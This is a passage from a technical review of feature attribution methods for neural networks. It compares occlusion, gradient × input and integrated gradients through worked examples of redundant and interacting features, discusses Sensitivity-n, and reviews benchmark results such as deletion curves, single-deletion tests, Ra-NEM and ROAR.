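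Other researchers use a real token as the baseline. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the end-of-sequence token, and the work on reasoning traces typically uses the padding token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has the cleanest solution. It uses a mask token in a model that learned to fill in masked text, so the token already means "no information at this position". The paper points out that ordinary next-token models have no such trained baseline. For those models, comparing two baselines is as useful as it is for occlusion.

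By completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(b), so comparing the two shows whether enough steps were used. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to get within 5%, and up to 1,000 for a translation system. In the *Self-Critique* experiments, three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters needed around 500 steps, while a Qwen model of similar size needed more and got 1,000. With the variant of the method in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), doubling the steps roughly halved the error, just as it halves the 2/m shortfall.

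Passing this check doesn't prove that the ranking has settled, because an overestimate for one feature can cancel an underestimate for another. It is better to also double the number of steps and compare the two lists, much as *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does for models of the Earth system. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) did both checks on routes through an image network. The total was already within 1% at eight steps. On the vast majority of images, the top routes at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with those at 512 steps.

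### Noise and wrong signs

Gradient maps of images usually look speckled, partly because of the network's architecture. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a simple example in which a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a uniform image two pixels at a time. When the target is the sum of the filter's outputs, one pixel in four gets a derivative of −1 and the rest get 1, even though all the pixels are identical. In a ResNet-50, *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traced much of the fine-grained noise to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Average pooling reduced the noise but did not remove it.

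The gradient is correct in the filter example. The calculation is linear, so blacking out single pixels would produce exactly the same pattern. A single pixel is too small a unit, and adding the scores within each 2 × 2 block gives 2 everywhere. Other noise may be less meaningful. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) sets out the competing explanations, including that the noise faithfully describes the network and that the slope of a piecewise-linear network changes abruptly from one tiny region to the next.

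SmoothGrad is a remedy for the second kind. It adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, taken at x + εₖ.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows that SmoothGrad gives the same result as the plain gradient on a linear model, because the slope is the same everywhere. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity unless the analyst multiplies it by the distance from the baseline. It also does little about saturation. In the example with x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would reach the sloping part below 1 about once in 3.5 million draws.

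Wrong signs are harder to spot than speckle. Ancona and colleagues found that on Inception V3, a deep image classifier, every gradient-based method they tested was poor at predicting whether removing features would raise or lower the output. In the small network, for example, gradient × input and integrated gradients both score feature b +3, but removing it raises the output by 2. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports gradient estimates that were anti-correlated with the measured effects, though for components inside small language models, not input features. Occluding a feature is therefore a good check before describing it as evidence for or against a prediction.

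Large gradients can also fall on parts of the input that contain no evidence. For *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one with a handwritten digit and one with a meaningless square pattern, in random order. The gradients of normally trained classifiers highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues think the pattern was highlighted because other images in the dataset have their digit in that position. Plausibly, the classifier is sensitive to that position because a digit could appear there, which doesn't make the pattern a reason for the prediction. The gradients of classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs highlighted only the digit.

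### Targets that make gradients meaningless

A single logit is a risky target because a classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore changes each logit's gradient but not the predictions. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this to manipulate gradients arbitrarily. Occlusion scores for a single logit have the same weakness. Using the difference between two logits, or a log-probability, avoids the problem because the added function cancels.

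KL divergence fails for a different reason. It measures how far an altered prediction q is from the original prediction p, across all possible outputs w:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_w p_w · log(p_w / q_w).

The divergence KL(p‖q) compares a language model's original next-token probabilities p with its probabilities q on an altered input. Its gradient is zero at the unaltered input, where the divergence is at its minimum, so it is not a useful target for gradient attribution there, even though it covers every possible next token. The derivative with respect to feature i is −Σ_w (p_w / q_w) · ∂q_w/∂xᵢ. At the unaltered input q equals p, so this reduces to −Σ_w ∂q_w/∂xᵢ, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

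When a feature's effect is measured as the KL divergence from the original prediction, every feature gets a gradient score of zero, whatever its real effect. Suppose removing a feature changes a two-class prediction from 90/10 to 50/50. The KL divergence is 0.37 (in natural logarithms), but gradient × input estimates it as 0. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) gives this as the reason for removing a model's internal features, rather than using gradients, to measure their effect on the whole output distribution.

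Occlusion works with KL divergence because it compares two separate runs. Integrated gradients can also use it, because the gradient is generally nonzero along the path, even though it is zero at the actual input. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) averages the gradients of a KL target along such a path to compare attributions inside a model. The difference it measured rose from 0.06 with one step, too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.26 with seven. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues use the curvature of the KL divergence instead of its gradient. They find the direction in the model's final hidden state that changes the prediction most, and score each token by its influence along that direction. This still takes only one backward pass. When the model has already given a reply, that reply's log-probability is a simpler target.

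## Why the two methods rank features differently

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). Some disagreement comes from choices such as the baseline and the target output. But occlusion and gradient methods can rank features differently even when those choices match, because they use the slope of the output at different inputs.

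### One formula for three scores

Gradient × input, occlusion and integrated gradients all multiply a distance by a slope:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (slope of f in feature i).

The distance from the baseline is the same in all three. Only the slope differs:

| Score | Slope it uses |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | the slope at the actual input |
| Occlusion | the average slope while feature i alone moves from its baseline value to its actual value |
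| Integrated gradients | the average slope while all the features make that move together |

It may seem odd to describe occlusion this way, since running it involves no derivatives. But if feature i moves from bᵢ to xᵢ and everything else stays fixed, its average slope times the distance it moved is the total change in the output. That change is f(x) − f(x with feature i removed), which is the occlusion score. Ancona and colleagues write it as an integral for a zero baseline, and the same step works for any other:

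occlusionᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with feature i at bᵢ + α(xᵢ − bᵢ) and every other feature at its actual value.

Gradient × input and occlusion can score feature i differently only if the output's slope with respect to feature i changes as that feature changes, meaning the output is nonlinear in it. Saturation is the extreme case. Occlusion and integrated gradients can differ only if that slope changes as the other features change, meaning the features interact.

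Gradient × input therefore equals occlusion exactly when the output is linear in each feature separately, even if the features interact strongly. For f = x₁·x₂ at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, with a zero baseline, the slope in x₁ is 2, so gradient × input scores x₁ at 6. Removing x₁ also lowers the output by 6. Trained networks are rarely linear in each feature. Badger (2022) notes in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data* that the two scores usually differ in deep networks, because the function's shape near the input is a poor guide to its shape further away.

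### Three features, two of them redundant

A small invented function shows how far apart the rankings can be. It has the same structure as the article about the bridge, where two of the three sentences gave the year:

f = 2a + 5·(1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)).

Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The function f adds 2 if feature a is present, and 5 if b, c, or both are present. All three are present in the input, so f = 7, and all are absent in the baseline, where f = 0.

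The slope in a is always 2, so a scores 2 under all three methods. The slope in b is 5·(1 − c). At the actual input c is 1, so the slope and gradient × input are both zero. Occlusion moves b while c stays at 1, so the slope is zero the whole way and the occlusion score is zero too. Integrated gradients move b and c together, so the slope is 5·(1 − α), which falls from 5 to 0 and averages 2.5. The same calculation applies to c.

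| Feature | Gradient × input | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Occlusion ranks a first, while integrated gradients rank it last. Removing features in each order gives these drops in the output (b and c tie under both methods, and breaking the tie the other way changes nothing):

| Number removed | Drop, by occlusion's ranking | Drop, by integrated gradients' ranking |
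|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (a) | 0 (b) |
| 2 | 2 (a, b) | 5 (b, c) |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

Occlusion gives the better single feature, and integrated gradients gives the better pair. No ranking can be best at both lengths, because the best single feature, a, is not in the best pair, b and c. Getting the best features at each length therefore requires a separate list for each, found by searching over groups of features.

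When several features carry the same evidence, integrated gradients overtake occlusion only when the list of top features is long enough to include every copy. Suppose two independent features add 2 each to the output, and three others carry the same evidence, which adds 9 as long as any one of them is present. Occlusion scores the five features (2, 2, 0, 0, 0), and integrated gradients score them (2, 2, 3, 3, 3). Removing the top two features lowers the output by 4 under occlusion's ranking but doesn't change it under integrated gradients' ranking, because one copy is left. Removing the top three lowers it by 4 under occlusion's ranking and by 9 under integrated gradients'.

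Both methods can also miss a redundant pair. If the 5 in the original function becomes 3, integrated gradients give (2, 1.5, 1.5) and rank a first, as occlusion does. Both methods' top two are then a and either b or c. Removing them lowers the output by 2, although removing b and c would lower it by 3. A redundant pair that contributes between 2 and 4 is the most important pair here, but neither method ranks it at the top, because integrated gradients split the credit between the copies and occlusion gives each copy none.

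Features that work only in combination produce a disagreement in the other direction. For

f = 2a + 3bc,

again with everything present, occlusion gives (2, 3, 3), since removing either b or c destroys the whole product. Integrated gradients give (2, 1.5, 1.5). Removing the top one costs 3 by occlusion's ranking and 2 by integrated gradients'. Removing the top two costs 3 by occlusion's ranking, which uses its second removal on a product that has already gone, and 5 by integrated gradients', which take out a and one half of the product.

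### How each method divides an interaction

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, account for these differences in general. They split a model's output into an independent effect for each feature and an interaction effect for each group of features, and prove that fourteen attribution methods are all weighted sums of these effects. Multiplying out the function with the redundant pair gives

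f = 2a + 5b + 5c − 5bc.

The independent effects are 2, 5 and 5, and b and c have an interaction effect of −5, which cancels the double counting. Occlusion gives every member of a group the group's whole interaction effect, so b and c each score 5 − 5 = 0. Integrated gradients divide the −5 equally between them, so each scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients divides each term among its features in proportion to their exponents, so the shares aren't always equal. For f = a·b² with both features at 1, it gives 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b. Occlusion gives 1 to each, because removing either one brings the output to zero. Gradient × input gives 1 to a and 2 to b. The score for b is higher because the output curves in b, so the slope at the input overstates the drop from removing it.

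Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should distribute each interaction effect exactly once, which integrated gradients does and occlusion doesn't. In their example, a scene classifier's output for "study room" is 3 for a book plus 2 if a book, a desk and a lamp are all present. Occlusion scores the three objects 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9 when the output is only 5. This objection is fair if the scores are meant to be shares of the output, but weaker if the goal is to find the single object the prediction most depends on, since removing the book does lower the output by 5.

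Economists describe the same choice in terms of paths. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) covers methods that move from the baseline to the actual input along some path and credit each feature with the changes its own movement causes. The straight path gives the Aumann–Shapley method, which integrated gradients use. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the features on one at a time and averages over every order. In the example, switching on b adds 5 if c is still off and nothing if c is already on, so the average is 2.5, the same as under Aumann–Shapley. Occlusion scores each feature by its contribution when it is switched on last. No single order can put every feature last, so the occlusion scores needn't add up to the total.

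A feature's standalone effect is what it contributes when it is added first, without the other features. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measures this effect and the in-context effect, which is what occlusion measures, and takes the difference between them as the interaction. When feature b has a standalone effect of 5 and an in-context effect of 0, the other features make it unnecessary. In 2a + 3bc, b has a standalone effect of 0 and an in-context effect of 3, so the other features amplify it. When the only interactions are products of two features, as in both examples, the integrated-gradients score is exactly halfway between the two effects.

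Occlusion has a common problem: it gives a score of zero to both duplicate and irrelevant features. The standalone effect helps distinguish them, because a duplicate can have an effect on its own and an irrelevant feature can't. Measuring it takes one extra run per feature, plus one on the empty input, but an input with only one feature present is far from anything in the training data. Oh's method also compares the feature with many background examples instead of one baseline. Its advantage is in describing how a feature acts, though it doesn't detect interactions more accurately than existing measures.

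Integrated gradients include interactions in their scores but don't reveal them. The scores (2, 2.5, 2.5) would be the same for

f = 2a + 2.5b + 2.5c,

which has no interaction at all. Comparing them with the occlusion scores separates the two cases, because on the additive function occlusion also gives (2, 2.5, 2.5). A cheaper check is to add up the occlusion scores and compare the sum with f(x) − f(b), which takes one extra run. In the function with the redundant pair, the sum is 2 and the total change is 7, so redundancy hides most of the output. In the bridge article, the three occlusion scores add up to 0.8, while removing all three sentences lowered the log-probability by 5.4. A sum that is too large, like the 9 for the study room, points to features that work in combination. A matching sum isn't conclusive, because redundancy in one part of the input can offset combinations in another.

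The disagreement also depends on what counts as one feature. If we treat b and c as a single feature, occlusion scores it 5, integrated gradients scores it 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, and the methods agree on everything. The interaction between b and c remains, but neither method has to divide it between features. This is another reason for a second run with larger units.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues proposed a property called Sensitivity-n for testing how well scores account for groups of features. A method has it for a given n if, for every group S of n features, the scores of the group add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed:

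Σ_{i in S} scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with S removed).

When n is the total number of features, this property is completeness, which integrated gradients always satisfy. The same property defines occlusion when n = 1.

Here is the test on the function with the redundant pair:

| Features removed | Actual drop | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of integrated-gradients scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
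| b | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| a and b | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| a and c | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| b and c | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| all three | 7 | 2 | 7 |

Occlusion has the property for n = 1 only and integrated gradients for n = 3 only. Since real methods nearly always fail for most n, Ancona and colleagues measure how close they come by the correlation between the summed scores and the actual drops. In the example, the correlations are:

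| n | Occlusion | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |

The reversal is total because, for each n, each column contains only two different values, so the correlation must be +1 or −1. On a real input, the reversal is much more gradual.

Correlation is also a looser test than the property itself. At n = 2, occlusion predicts two of the three drops exactly and misses the other by 5, while integrated gradients predict one exactly and miss the others by 2.5 each. The absolute errors add up to 5 for both methods, but occlusion gets the worst possible correlation and integrated gradients get the best. Correlation measures whether groups with larger sums have larger drops, not whether the sums are the right size. That is reasonable for judging a ranking, but a correlation of 1 doesn't mean the scores can be read as amounts.

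Ancona and colleagues prove that no method in their comparison has Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly. In the example, Sensitivity-1 requires b and c to score 0 each, but Sensitivity-2 requires their scores to add up to 5. No pair of scores meets both requirements, so a better formula couldn't fix the problem. Three features have seven possible groups, and three scores are too few to describe seven unrelated drops.

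The proof assumes that every nonlinear model has a pair of features like b and c, which isn't quite right. For f = a² + b² with a zero baseline, occlusion and integrated gradients both score the features a² and b², and the scores in any group add up to the drop in output when that group is removed. The function is nonlinear, but its features don't interact. Gradient × input scores them 2a² and 2b², twice the correct amounts, so the methods still don't all pass. Interactions between features cause errors in the occlusion and integrated gradients scores, but strong curvature alone does not.

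In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They show that eight attribution methods, including these three, all fit a linear model to the network, but over different sets of altered inputs. Gradient × input uses inputs close to the actual one, integrated gradients uses scaled-down copies of the whole input, and occlusion uses changes in one feature at a time. Their "no free lunch" theorem states that for any explanation that fits well over one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its error is at least as large as the gap between the network and the best linear model. In the example, even the best linear model, with a free constant, is off by 1.25 for some combination of present and absent features. If the network is linear, there is no gap, and one explanation can be right for every input.

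They conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies which changes to the input it should describe. For a short list of features, the choice is between single removal, joint removal and sufficiency. Occlusion exactly measures the effect of removing a single feature, but neither occlusion nor integrated gradients exactly measures the effect of removing several together.

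### The experiment behind the starting claim

Ancona and colleagues measured these correlations on four datasets:

| Data | Models | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four different activation functions | 98–99% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | a convolutional network | 80.5% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | Inception V3, already trained | 95.9% |
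| IMDB (film reviews) | a shallow fully connected network and an LSTM | 87.3% for both |

An image has too many groups of pixels to test them all, so they drew 100 random groups for each input and each n. They removed each group by setting it to zero, then correlated the changes in output with the groups' summed scores. They varied n from one feature to about 80% of them and averaged the correlations over a thousand inputs from each dataset.

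Occlusion had a correlation of 1 at n = 1, which fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. On the simpler models, it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized groups. Ancona and colleagues based their claim about occlusion on these results. They recommended integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing interactions and other nonlinear effects across the whole input.

Two other results fit the relation between the three scores. On the shallow film-review network, all the methods gave the same scores, with correlations near the maximum for almost every n. Each word contributed about the same amount whatever the other words were, so there was almost no interaction to divide. On a fully connected digit network with tanh activations, gradient × input behaved more like occlusion than the other gradient methods did, probably because the output was nearly linear in each pixel, even though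 the pixels interacted.

They also compared the rankings directly on an image of a handwritten zero, using a convolutional network with sigmoid activations. Integrated gradients, unlike occlusion, gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. They then removed pixels one at a time in each ranking's order. Occlusion's order lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, integrated gradients' order had lowered it further. They argue that this happens because no single pixel in the middle matters much when the others still show that the middle is empty, while changing many of them together lowers the score. The example with three copies showed the same pattern, with integrated gradients doing better only once the list included all three.

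The crossing also depends on the baseline. The baseline was zero, which is mid-grey in these images, so removing a background pixel changed its value. If the baseline had been the background value, every pixel in the empty middle would have scored zero under all three methods. Integrated gradients could not have ranked those pixels highly, and the two curves might have crossed somewhere else or not at all.

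### What the experiment can support

The evidence for occlusion at n = 1 is circular, because the test compares occlusion's scores with the drops that define them. Occlusion would get a perfect correlation on any model, including an untrained one. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) ran the test with 8 × 8 pixel tiles on two larger image networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Occlusion with tiles of that size correlated perfectly for small n, which they attributed to its scores being the same drops the test measures.

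For larger n, the test removes random groups of features rather than top-ranked ones. A digit image has 784 pixels, and a random group of 20 shares on average only about 0.5 pixels with any given top 20. The test therefore almost never removes the features on a short list together, although someone using the list would want to know the effect of doing so. It is also unlikely to detect a single redundant pair. The chance that a random group of 20 contains both members of a given pair is about 1 in 1,600, so the chance that any of the 100 groups contains both is only about 6%.

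Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, where they classify Sensitivity-n as a measure of the whole attribution map and the deletion test as a measure of its highest-scoring features. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. If it scores hundreds of minor pixels accurately but puts the wrong ones in its top five, its correlation over random groups may barely drop. Conversely, a falling correlation at large n doesn't show that occlusion's top five are wrong.

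The deletion curves do test top-ranked features, so they are better evidence for the claim. They show that occlusion can give the better short list and then lose its lead as the list grows. In the three-feature example, the lead lasts for only one feature. But the published curves seem to come from a single image and a single network, so it would take tests on many inputs to establish how often this happens and how many features the lead usually lasts for.

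Ancona and colleagues left out the plain gradient because its absolute value can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, which is a good reason to exclude it from a test of signed sums. Their claim therefore compares occlusion only with integrated gradients and a few related methods. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is the oldest gradient method and takes the least compute.

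The features were single pixels or words. For images, this probably makes the contrast sharper than it would be with larger units, because neighbouring pixels are highly redundant. On bigger networks, single pixels are too small for the test to work. When Schulz and colleagues masked single pixels, every method's correlation was in the lowest tenth of the scale and the methods were hard to tell apart. When they masked tiles, the correlations rose to around 30% of the scale.

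The models are also old and mostly small. The digit networks had a few layers each, and the text models had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, with each word represented by 32 numbers. Only Inception V3 was large for its time, and none of the models was a transformer. The algebra of the three scores applies to any differentiable model, so redundancy and combination will cause the same disagreements in a modern language model. These experiments can't show how often those disagreements occur there, and therefore can't show which method gives the better list of five.

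Later work on transformers only partly supports the claim. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) ran Sensitivity-n on an image transformer with 196 patches. Occlusion did best when only a few patches were missing, but in their deletion tests, plain gradients beat both occlusion and integrated gradients.

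## Checking a ranking, and what published comparisons found

On that image transformer, occlusion did best in one test and lost to plain gradients in another, although the model and the scores were the same. Such disagreements are common because attribution tests change the input in different ways. Single deletion removes one feature at a time. Deletion and insertion curves remove or restore features in ranked order. Retraining tests remove the top features from a whole dataset and train a new model on what is left. Other tests use a model that follows a known rule and check whether the scores pick out the features it uses.

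The function with the redundant pair, f = 2a + 5·(1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)), shows how much the choice of test matters. Because b and c are interchangeable, it has only three different rankings:

| Ranking | Output after removing 1, 2 and 3 features | Average | Output after restoring 1, 2 and 3 features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 5, 5, 0 | 3.3 | 2, 7, 7 | 5.3 |
| b, c, a | 7, 2, 0 | 3.0 | 5, 5, 7 | 5.7 |
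| b, a, c | 7, 5, 0 | 4.0 | 5, 7, 7 | 6.3 |

A good ranking has a low average for removal and a high one for restoration. The ranking a, b, c starts with the feature whose removal alone has the largest effect, so it does best on a single-deletion test. The ranking b, c, a does best on the removal test, while b, a, c does best on the restoration test and worst on removal. The three tests correspond to single removal, joint removal and sufficiency, so a published score is mainly useful to someone who wants the kind of list that its test favors.

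### Removing one feature at a time

A single-deletion test removes each feature alone, records the drop in the output and compares the drops with a method's scores. Those drops are the occlusion scores, so occlusion gets a perfect result by definition, as it does on Sensitivity-n at n = 1. The test is therefore no use for evaluating occlusion, but it does measure how well a gradient method substitutes for it.

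The most careful version comes from Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, who tested 23 methods on ImageNet. Their in-domain single-deletion score takes four steps:

1. Divide an image into 16 patches that don't overlap.
2. Replace one patch with zeros and record how far the logit of the target class falls. Do this for every patch.
3. Add up the method's pixel scores within each patch.
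4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, then average it over all the images.

Spearman correlation compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

"In-domain" means that before the test, they fine-tuned each network on images, half of which had one random patch missing, so that it wouldn't react to a blank patch merely because it had never seen one. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images hardly changed (76.1% before, 76.9% after). When they hid the most damaging patch in each image, accuracy was 42% before fine-tuning and 54% after, so fine-tuning removed about a third of the damage. Part of that improvement presumably came from the network getting used to blank patches, although it may also have learned to rely less on any one patch.

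The drawback is that the test is run on a slightly different network from the original. Hesse and colleagues found that the two versions of ResNet-50 differed by 0.049 on average in the probability they gave the target class, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The small difference is reassuring for a comparison of methods, but someone explaining a particular prediction still needs to test the network that made it.

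The results for ResNet-50 are below, along with two tests on the original network. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Single deletion, fine-tuned network | Single deletion, original network | Deletion in ranked order, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
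| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 | 0.480 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Gradient × input | 0.070 | 0.056 | 0.124 |

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from gradients at a late layer of the network, and RISE averages over many random masks. The best score in the first column is 0.255, so none of these methods is a good substitute for removing the patches. With 16 patches, there is little reason not to run occlusion.

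BagNet-33 did far better, at 0.797. This network scores small image regions separately and combines the results, so its output is close to a simple sum. This fits the algebra of the previous section, where disagreements come from nonlinearity and interactions. Methods scored lower as ResNets got deeper, and most scored lower on a vision transformer than on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues had expected larger networks to be harder to attribute correctly.

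Two common ways of cleaning up a gradient map lowered the scores. Taking absolute values reduced the score of integrated gradients with a zero baseline from 0.196 to 0.111, and SmoothGrad reduced it to 0.049. The test uses signed drops, and absolute values discard the sign. But in the ranked-order test, absolute values raised the same method's score from 0.162 to 0.264, so whether to keep the sign depends on which removals the scores are meant to predict.

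Using random noise or a blurred image in place of zeros gave almost the same order of methods, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. But with smaller patches, 64 per image, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare.

### Why integrated gradients can beat RISE

Gradients predicted single removals better than RISE did, but this doesn't show that they predict them better than occlusion does. RISE hides random parts of the image many times and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel is visible. A pixel's score therefore describes its effect when much of the rest of the image is already missing.

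In the function with the redundant pair, suppose each feature is visible half the time, independently of the others. When a is visible, the output averages 2 + 5 × ¾ = 5.75, because at least one of b and c is visible three times out of four. When b is visible, the output averages 1 + 5 = 6, and the same holds for c. RISE therefore ranks b and c above a, as integrated gradients do, although a is the only feature whose removal changes the full output.

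Plain occlusion was not among the 23 methods because it would have reproduced the occlusion scores they were tested against. The result shows that one gradient method predicted those scores better than one random-mask method did, so it doesn't contradict occlusion's advantage on single removals.

The order reverses when the features are removed one after another, with RISE scoring 0.480 and integrated gradients 0.162. Most of the images in that test have many patches missing, which makes them much closer to the images RISE uses to compute its scores. Integrated gradients also leads on single deletion with the original network, by 0.208 to 0.192, so fine-tuning doesn't explain the reversal.

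### Deletion and insertion curves

To draw a deletion curve, researchers remove features from the intact input, starting with the highest ranked, and record the model's output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. For an insertion curve, they start with every feature hidden and restore the features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. They usually summarise each curve by the area under it, which is the average output over all the steps. They often replace deleted features with zeros and start insertion from a blurred image.

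The area under the curve is a poor measure for someone who wants a short list, because it weights every list length equally. In an image of 50,000 pixels, the first 100 removals get only 0.2% of the weight. A method can therefore get the best score by ranking the middle of the list well, even if its top five are wrong. Reading the curve at the lengths of interest avoids this problem, but published figures are usually areas.

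Unlike a rank correlation, the area under the curve also depends on the model's confidence. Hesse and colleagues point out that recalibrating a model can change this area even if the ranking is just as good, so areas from different models aren't comparable.

A third complication is that the scores describe the intact input, while most of the curve comes from inputs with many features missing. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the scores after every deletion, gradient × input and both versions of integrated gradients, with their signs kept, went from among the worst methods in the test to the best. A gradient ranking can therefore be good for choosing the next feature to remove but out of date after twenty removals. Recomputing the scores is useful for finding features to remove together, but the resulting sequence isn't an attribution of the original prediction, because the scores at each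 step are for a different input.

### Training a method for the curves

If a high score on these curves is the goal, a method can learn to produce one. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did this with a method called Ra-NEM. A second network reads the internal representations of the classifier and outputs a score for every pixel. The classifier itself never changes. Each training step works like this:

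1. Choose a list length k at random.
2. Keep the k highest-scoring pixels and replace the rest with zeros, a blurred image or noise.
3. Run the classifier on the result.
4. Adjust the second network so that the classifier gives its original prediction a higher probability.

Every value of k is equally likely, so the average over many steps is the area under the insertion curve. Selecting the top k features has no useful derivative, so the method adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation of the cutoff in the backward pass.

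Keeping the top pixels trains the network for sufficiency. The paper treats insertion and deletion as equivalent when both use the same replacement, which holds because its deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. The usual deletion curve removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so it can disagree with insertion. For example, the ranking b, a, c in the table above is best for insertion and worst for deletion.

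Møller and colleagues also prove that if the best set of each size contains the best set of the size below, a single ranking is best at every length, and maximising the area finds it. In the three-feature function, this condition holds for keeping features, since the best sets are {b}, then {a, b}, then all three. It fails for removing features, since the best sets are {a} and then {b, c}. Møller and colleagues accept that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who shows a single map of importance is already assuming it.

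They compared nine methods on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, measuring the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 |
| RISE | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG-16, 0.139 behind RISE. RISE did poorly on the vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth, rounded maps suit older convolutional networks better than networks that divide the image into patches. If so, a method's rank depends on the network's architecture as much as on the method itself.

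The size of the gap between methods also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. On ConvNeXt, RISE led integrated gradients by 0.128 with noise, 0.076 with zeros and 0.038 with blur. The order stayed the same, but a researcher would have reported a clear win using noise and a narrow one using blur.

A method trained on a test should do well on it, so the headline score is weak evidence that Ra-NEM is more faithful in general. A related test, which measures how much of the image must be removed before the predicted class changes, gives some support. On ResNet-50, the class changed after removing 17% of the image in Ra-NEM's order, 24% in RISE's and 31% in integrated gradients'. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21%, 44% and 53%. Randomising the classifier's weights also changed the attributions almost completely, so the second network hadn't just learned to outline objects.

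Still, Ra-NEM predicts which pixels matter without removing anything from the image, and the paper includes cases where it marks the wrong area. It can suggest a list of important pixels, but confirming that list requires removing pixels from the actual input. The comparison doesn't include plain occlusion. The paper calls RISE and several mask-optimising methods "occlusion-based", so a reader who sees only that label could easily think the results apply to plain occlusion.

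### Retraining after removal, and mask leakage

Fine-tuning on images with one missing patch works for single deletions, but a deletion curve may remove most of the image. ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, deals with this by training a new model at every stage. The researcher ranks the pixels of every image in the dataset, removes, for example, the top 10%, trains a new model on the altered images, and measures its accuracy on altered test images. The researcher repeats this for larger shares of pixels and for every attribution method. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further.

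ROAR measures whether the removed pixels contained information that a model could not find elsewhere, not whether the original model used those pixels. For the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful ranking puts the snow first. But once the snow is removed, the retrained model can learn to recognise the dog, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful ranking scores poorly. ROAR favours rankings that cover all the evidence for a class, including redundant evidence, whether or not the original model relied on it.

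Retraining also makes comparisons less direct, because each attribution method gets its own set of models. Testing 23 methods at five levels of removal would take 115 models, and some of the differences in accuracy could come from training. Hesse and colleagues need only one fine-tuned model for all the methods, and fine-tuning ResNet-50 took about seven hours. SmoothGrad makes attributions worse under both approaches.

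The more serious problem is mask leakage, where the pattern of removed pixels reveals the class. For example, if removing a dog leaves a grey patch with the dog's outline, a retrained model can learn to recognise that shape, so its accuracy stays high even though the dog's pixels have been removed.

Hesse and colleagues describe leakage with the mutual information between the class C and the mask M:

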